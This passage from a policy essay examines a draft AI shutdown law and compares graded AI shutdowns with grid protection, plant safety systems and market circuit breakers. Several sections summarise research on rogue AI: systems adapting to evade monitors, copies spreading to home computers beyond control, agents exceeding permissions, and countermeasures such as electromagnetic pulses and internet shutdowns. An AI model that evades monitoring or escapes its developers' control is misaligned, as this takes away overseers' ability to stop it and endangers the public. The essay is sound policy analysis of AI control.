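A bigger worry is that officials could misuse the power. The June order reached Anthropic less than four months after President Trump had banned its technology from federal agencies. By Anthropic's account, the government's letter gave no details, so outsiders could not rule out a reprisal, though the timing doesn't prove one. The draft requires the Secretary to explain each order to Congress but sets no deadline, and it does not require an explanation to the company. Requiring written reasons within a day would be an easy safeguard.

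Americans had a similar argument in 2010, when three senators proposed emergency powers over private computer networks and critics called the bill an "internet kill switch". In January 2011 Egypt's government cut off the internet during mass protests. The sponsors then rewrote their bill to say that no official could shut down the internet, but it still did not pass. The comparison is imperfect because an order to stop one AI model leaves people other ways to communicate, but more and more people get their news and advice from a few models.

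An order to shut down a model raises a question of free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A developer could argue that a shutdown order restrains speech, or its users' right to receive information. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they were. An order that stopped an agent from making payments would be easier to defend than one that stopped a model from answering questions about an election, which is another reason to prefer narrow shutdowns.

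The law could increase or reduce competition. The revenue threshold spares small developers the cost of compliance and may also draw customers to them who want a model that officials can't order offline. Foreign buyers have more reason than most to look for alternatives, because the June order targeted them. If many moved to freely downloadable models, which no developer can recall, the law would reduce the share of AI use that a shutdown order can reach.

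Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that who triggers a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified all remain "dangerously unclear". The Texas division of labour suggests part of an answer. Officials could specify the result they need, such as ending an agent's access to payment systems within two hours, and let the company decide what to cut off to achieve it. The June order instead specified what to cut off, and Anthropic had no way to make a cut that narrow.

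### Who pays for a shutdown

The draft does not compensate developers or their customers, or protect developers from customer lawsuits for obeying an order. Many contracts excuse a company that has to follow a government order, but a customer might argue that the developer's own carelessness caused the order. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, a lawyer explains the consequences for corporate technology chiefs, who would have to find replacements for a service that the government could stop without notice.

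The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but the government probably would not have to pay for a shutdown it orders. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered most gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to more urgent work. The mine owners sued, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing, because it had only stopped the mines from operating and had not taken them over. A shutdown order to an AI developer looks similar.

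Refusing all compensation gives developers a reason to keep quiet about faults. Suppose reporting a fault would lead to an order that costs the developer $60 million, and there is a 5% chance that someone else will discover the fault if the developer says nothing. The expected cost of silence is 5% of the sum of that $60 million and any fine for concealment, so reporting would cost less only if the fine exceeded $1.14 billion. At $2 million a day, the draft's fines would take 570 days to reach that amount. If the government paid half the losses of developers who reported promptly, the fine would only have to exceed $540 million.

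The US Department of Agriculture compensates farmers for healthy birds destroyed in a bird flu outbreak, but not for birds that have already died of the disease, so a farmer who reports early receives more. To discourage carelessness, it requires a farm that has had one outbreak to pass a biosecurity audit before qualifying again. A scheme for AI could likewise pay for downtime only from the time a company reports a problem, and refuse companies that had skipped their drills.

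Customers have a stronger claim to compensation than developers, because they had no part in the fault. Paying all of them in full would be very expensive and would discourage them from arranging fallbacks. A fund that developers paid into could cover urgent needs first, such as extra staff at a hospital that had lost access to its model.

### Orders that cross borders

An order to an American developer can stop a model in every country, because the company controls its servers from the United States. A clinic in Lisbon could lose its service through a decision in Washington that it had no right to contest. An order to a developer abroad is much harder to enforce. The draft does not exempt foreign companies, and CISA could investigate outside the United States "consistent with applicable law", but the agency would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets.

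Two governments might also give conflicting instructions. The draft would require a developer to preserve telemetry, which could include European users' messages. If those users asked the developer to delete their data, European privacy law might require it to comply, because the exception for legal obligations covers duties under European law but not American law.

Grid operators avoid most such conflicts because their countries share a rulebook. NERC's standards apply in the United States and much of Canada, and regulators in each country enforce them. The two governments also investigated the 2003 blackout together. An agreement on AI could begin with something much smaller, such as a list of officials in each country who must answer the phone at any hour and a promise to warn them before a worldwide withdrawal.

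### Preparing before an incident

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined what governments and developers would need in order to respond to a loss of control in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They found no common framework for analysing such events and no agreement on the best warning signs. Detection depended on pre-release tests and the developers' own monitoring, with little outside checking. Companies' published safety frameworks contained no clear thresholds for treating an incident as an emergency.

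They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers should also write escalation protocols, train with them regularly and prepare "rapid and flexible" containment measures. Governments should consider compulsory reporting, keep better track of computing resources, and protect employees who disclose dangers.

The AI Kill Switch Act, drafted a year later, covers the definition and the reporting but leaves out regular exercises and protection for whistleblowers. Both could matter more than the shutdown order itself, because the Secretary can act only on what somebody has reported. An engineer who sees a monitor failing at an AI company needs to be able to call someone who will act on the warning. FirstEnergy's control room failed to act on warnings in 2003.

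Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger, and that conventional security tools such as firewalls may not be enough. Even a perfect chain of command would not help in that situation, though it could in more ordinary cases, such as a faulty update or a runaway payment agent, where officials and companies lose hours working out who is responsible.

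In a modest first exercise, CISA, one developer, one cloud company and a few willing customers could simulate a faulty model on a Friday evening, when the people who hold the right credentials are at home. They would measure how long each call took and how many requests were still getting through after the developer reported that the model had stopped. The developer could run a test copy of the model with made-up customers, so no real service would be at risk.

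## Where the comparison with the grid fails

Grid protection works partly because of physical properties that AI services lack. It also depends on companies being unavoidably exposed to one another's failures, and on faults staying in one place.

### No single measure of trouble

Automatic load shedding works because every substation can read the same frequency, which stops falling once relays have disconnected enough customers. AI has no equivalent measurement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes part of the danger as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control, but adds that neither quantity has an agreed measure.

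The source of the trouble may be just as unclear. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants playing senior US security officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was behind it.

However, much of grid protection doesn't use frequency either. The relays that isolate a faulty line measure current and voltage on that line, and in 2025 Spain's grid was already failing while its frequency looked normal. An AI operator can also use local checks, such as looking for two payments on the same claim. The comparison therefore holds well for isolating one faulty agent but is much weaker for broad cuts that escalate automatically, because a developer has no reading that shows when it has cut enough.

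### Faults that respond

Unlike a short circuit, a capable AI system, or a person using one, might adapt to avoid detection. This undermines backup protection, which depends on two devices rarely missing the same fault. A fraudster who finds a request that gets past two monitors can send it a thousand times, and both may miss it every time.

The best remedy is to put the stop control out of reach of the system it is meant to stop. Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, requires that workers be able to trigger emergency functions by hand, using equipment physically different from the programmable parts of the system. An AI developer could similarly give its staff a manual switch that disconnects a group of servers from the network.

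### Copies on other people's machines

A grid operator can deal with a fault by opening the right breaker, but an AI developer that shuts down its own service does not stop a stolen copy of the weights or a model it has released for anyone to download. The usual reply is that large models need a lot of hardware, which is hard to hide.

In late 2026, running a model for a great many people takes a large data center, but running one copy does not. A model with a trillion numbers in its weights, each taking up half a byte, is a 500-gigabyte file. It fits on seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a standard AI server holds eight. Such a server uses roughly 10 kilowatts, so a site could run almost 5,000 of them and stay below the 50-megawatt threshold of PJM's registry of large customers. A smaller model, with 30 billion numbers, would take up 15 gigabytes and could run on a good gaming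 computer.

A large operation is harder to hide. If each server can handle 50 requests at once, handling a million at once takes 20,000 servers and about 200 megawatts, and officials could probably find a site that size. But a thief who wants one agent to break into one company needs only one server.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated the readiness of the technology that governments would need to find and control AI hardware. "High" means no technological hurdle remains, "medium" means the measure still needs significant work, and "low" means it has no working prototype.

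| Measure | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting data centres periodically | High |
| Concentrating AI chips in registered data centres | Medium |
| Building chips that can prove where they are | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Low |
| Designing models that run only on particular hardware | Low |

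The ratings are preliminary and cover only technology. Inspecting a data centre in a rival country requires no new technology, but that country would have to consent. The measures that are ready also suit large sites, and none of those that might reach a copy on a private server or a home computer is ready. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years, and warn that chips will become harder to track the longer governments wait.

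In an emergency, investigators might trace a rogue system through its internet address. Shutting it down is fairly simple if it runs in a few data centres, but Barnett and colleagues think that finding many copies on home computers could be "effectively impossible". To slow the spread, they suggest that cloud companies, financial services and online job sites check that their customers are real people. Such checks would suit a graded shutdown because a bank can apply them to suspicious accounts first and relax them later.

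The last-resort measures they list are not graded. These are shutting down parts of the power grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic weapons, and using cyber weapons, and they do not know whether any of them would work.

### An electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and AI against AI

Vermeer (2025) examined some of these extreme measures for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. The paper assumes that a rogue AI has spread or will soon spread around the world, and that it threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government. It covers only measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone, and leaves out local ones such as cutting power to a data centre.

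A nuclear weapon detonated in space sends an intense electromagnetic pulse to the ground, which can burn out electronics. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. Inside a windowless building with metal siding, the field is ten times weaker, so the same antenna would receive about 50 volts. Data centres may be well shielded in this way, but power lines run for miles in the open, and long wires pick up more energy. Such an attack might therefore spare many of the AI's servers and wreck the grid that hospitals depend on.

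The attack would also take about 150 weapons to cover a tenth of the world's land, since Vermeer estimates that each detonation would produce a strong field over about 100,000 square kilometres. Other nuclear powers could mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate.

An internet shutdown would be less destructive but might not work. Officials could try to stop the largest networks from exchanging routes, disable the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses, or disconnect the cables and the buildings where networks meet. The directory may be the most practical target, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its top level have their headquarters in the United States. But many computers keep copies that would still work for about a day, and programs can communicate without the directory if they already have the addresses. The physical network has more than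 1,000 meeting points and hundreds of undersea cables, too many to disconnect quickly.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine, without the internet to coordinate the work. Meanwhile they would have to cope with disruption to finance, traffic control and public safety.

The remaining option is to use other AI programs against the rogue system. One type would copy itself onto computers and use up the processing power the rogue system needs. Another would find the rogue system and delete it. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, and less destructive, but calls them highly speculative. They might be too weak to defeat the rogue system if they are restricted enough to stay under human control, and might become a second emergency if they aren't.

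Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, so governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning joint responses before a crisis. The last stage of a grid's emergency measures is a blackout, and operators know how to recover from one. A graded shutdown of AI has no dependable last stage, so its earlier stages have to work before copies of the AI spread.

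### Chemical plants and the safe way to stop

Chemical plants and oil platforms also have staged shutdowns. A trade guide, Control and Instrumentation's *Shutdown Level Hierarchy & Shutdown Philosophy*, lists seven levels, from switching off one piece of equipment to abandoning the plant. *Types of Safety Shutdown System*, a post on an engineers' forum, gives the usual rule that a shutdown at one level triggers all the narrower ones but never a broader one.

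An AI service could easily break that rule. Suppose the insurer's administrator revokes the payment agent's key, and the agent's software retries a thousand times. An abuse filter might classify the retries as an attack and block the insurer's entire account, including the clerks' access. The developer would have to test for such chains of events before relying on key revocation to stop only the agent.

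Plant engineers also have to decide what counts as a safe state. According to *Trips and Interlocks*, another forum post, some processes become safe when the power goes off, but others need continued action such as emergency cooling. Similarly, a chatbot is safe as soon as it stops, but an agent that is moving patient records between two databases may need to finish or reverse the move before it stops.

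Equipment can also become dangerous after it has been shut down. In October 2002, a distillation column exploded at a chemical plant in Pascagoula, Mississippi, injuring three workers. Staff had shut the column down five weeks earlier and believed it was isolated. But 1,200 gallons of a chemical remained inside, and steam leaking through closed valves slowly heated it. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Safety Digest* advises plants to physically disconnect idle equipment and keep monitoring it. A suspended agent that still has working credentials and a scheduled task needs similar precautions.

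Restarting is dangerous too. The CSB quotes an industry finding that accidents are five times as common during startup as in normal operation. The figure comes from a 1992 report on property losses and may be out of date, but all three accidents in the digest followed a startup or shutdown.

Plant shutdown equipment can have hidden failures, just as relays can, so the British safety regulator HSE covers regular tests in its guidance *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*. Suppose a stop control has a 2% chance each year of failing unnoticed. On average, it will be out of order about 1% of the time if engineers test it every year, and about 5% of the time if they test it every five years.

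Plant engineers can at least trace every pipe, whereas an AI developer often doesn't know which programs depend on its model.

### Competing companies and trading halts

Utilities on the same grid are physically connected, so one that refuses to shed load may black itself out along with everyone else. But when an AI company withdraws a faulty model, its competitors gain customers, which gives each company a reason to delay withdrawing its own.

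Stock exchanges compete too, but American exchanges all halt trading at the same time because they follow the same rules. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The 7% halt took effect four times in ten days in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread.

According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities on time and kept a joint telephone call open throughout. The futures exchange CME had to halt its trading manually, about a minute later each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the gap. The group judged that the halts calmed the market without doing harm. Its members were exchanges, the industry's self-regulator and advisers from trading firms, so they were partly assessing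 their own work.

When several AI models share a fault, a common shutdown rule can keep companies from losing customers to one another, because it would stop all the faulty models and no company would gain. The rule does not help when only one company's model is faulty. That company would still lose customers to its rivals if it shut the model down, so it would need a legal duty or a large enough liability to make it act.

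The exchanges needed several attempts to set their thresholds. In 1988 they chose falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, then equal to 12% and 19%. They later raised the limits to 350 and 550 points, but by October 1997 the index had risen so much that a fall of only 4.5% halted trading. The exchanges then switched to percentages. A fixed limit on an agent's requests would likewise become more restrictive as the customer's business grew.

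China's version lasted four days. From the start of 2016, a 5% move in the country's main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at Finland's central bank. Falling prices closed the market on 4 January and again on 7 January, the second time half an hour after it opened. The regulator suspended the scheme that night. FinanceAsia's *China suspends circuit-breaker amid market madness* quotes the regulator's explanation that "the negative effect is bigger than the positive one".

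The halt itself may have hastened the selling, through what traders call the magnet effect. After the 5% halt, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had a reason to do it immediately. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, says that "fear of an imminent trading halt causes some investors to sell aggressively".

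Economists disagree about how strong the magnet effect is. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compared a model market with and without a halt, then checked the results against S&P 500 futures trading from 2013 to 2020. Prices swung more widely and trading increased as the market approached the threshold. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the Chinese halts failed to stabilise prices and delayed their adjustment to news, though not all research on China finds a magnet effect.

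Evidence from March 2020 suggests that thresholds do not attract prices strongly. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, published by the exchanges' trade association, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group noted that after each halt the index fell further, to between 8% and 12.2% below the previous close, but never reached the 13% threshold. If the attraction were strong, at least one of those falls might have reached it. But the American thresholds are six or seven percentage points apart and the Chinese ones were only two, so the four halts in New York are weak evidence about the Chinese design.

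AI customers could also rush to finish work before a shutdown. Suppose a service runs at 80% of capacity, and the developer announces that it will withdraw the model in two hours. If customers bring forward half of the work they had planned for the six hours after the withdrawal, they add 6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.4 hours of full-capacity work to the 1.6 hours already due. The service would then receive four hours of work in two hours, twice its capacity, and might fail before the withdrawal. The developer could prevent this by limiting each customer to its usual rate when it announces the withdrawal.

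### Whether a switch encourages risk

A developer that trusts its off switch may release systems it would otherwise have withheld. Mark Beall argued for shutdown controls by remarking that brakes let cars go fast, but the remark also describes this danger. How serious the danger is depends on how well the switch works.

Suppose a new agent would earn its developer $10 million but has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of harm, for which the developer would have to pay. The expected harm is $20 million, so the developer does not release it. The developer then installs a switch that it believes will prevent 90% of the harm. It now expects only $2 million of harm, so the release looks worthwhile. But if the switch prevents only 40%, the expected harm is $12 million, and everyone would have been better off with neither the switch nor the agent. The release is worthwhile only if the switch prevents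 more than half of the harm.

For an agent that the developer would have released anyway, even the poor switch reduces the expected harm by $8 million. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to rely on an untested switch, but only a weak reason to go without a switch. Nobody knows how many releases would depend on having a switch. A regulator could reduce the risk by giving developers credit only for what they have shown in drills. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, is more optimistic and sees resilience and risk management as core parts of competing in AI.

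When developers decide whether to publish a model's weights, they should almost entirely disregard the shutdown switch, because after publication it controls only their own copy.

### How far a graded shutdown reaches

| Kind of incident | How well a graded shutdown works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| An abusive customer | Well, with little collateral damage | The customer may return under another name or use an openly released model |
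| A faulty model version | Well, if a sound earlier version is ready | Without one, customers who have no fallback lose their service |
| An agent that exceeds its permissions | Partly | The agent may hold unrecorded credentials or be active in other companies' systems |
| A copy outside its owner's control | Poorly | Somebody has to find the hardware and make its owner switch it off |

A graded shutdown works best where every request passes through the developer's gateway. When an agent is loose in other companies' systems, several owners have to act, but each can still limit what it shuts off and restore it later.

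If a copy of the model runs on rented servers, the cloud company can close one account and leave its other customers alone, so a graded response is still possible. If it runs on a private machine, officials need to find the building and may need a court order. If the model has spread to thousands of home computers, no known method can reliably stop it without disrupting other systems.

An incident can also get harder to contain as it develops. An intruder might begin with one employee's stolen password, and the developer could stop them by cancelling it. Once the intruder has copied the weights to a server abroad, the developer would need help from another country's police.
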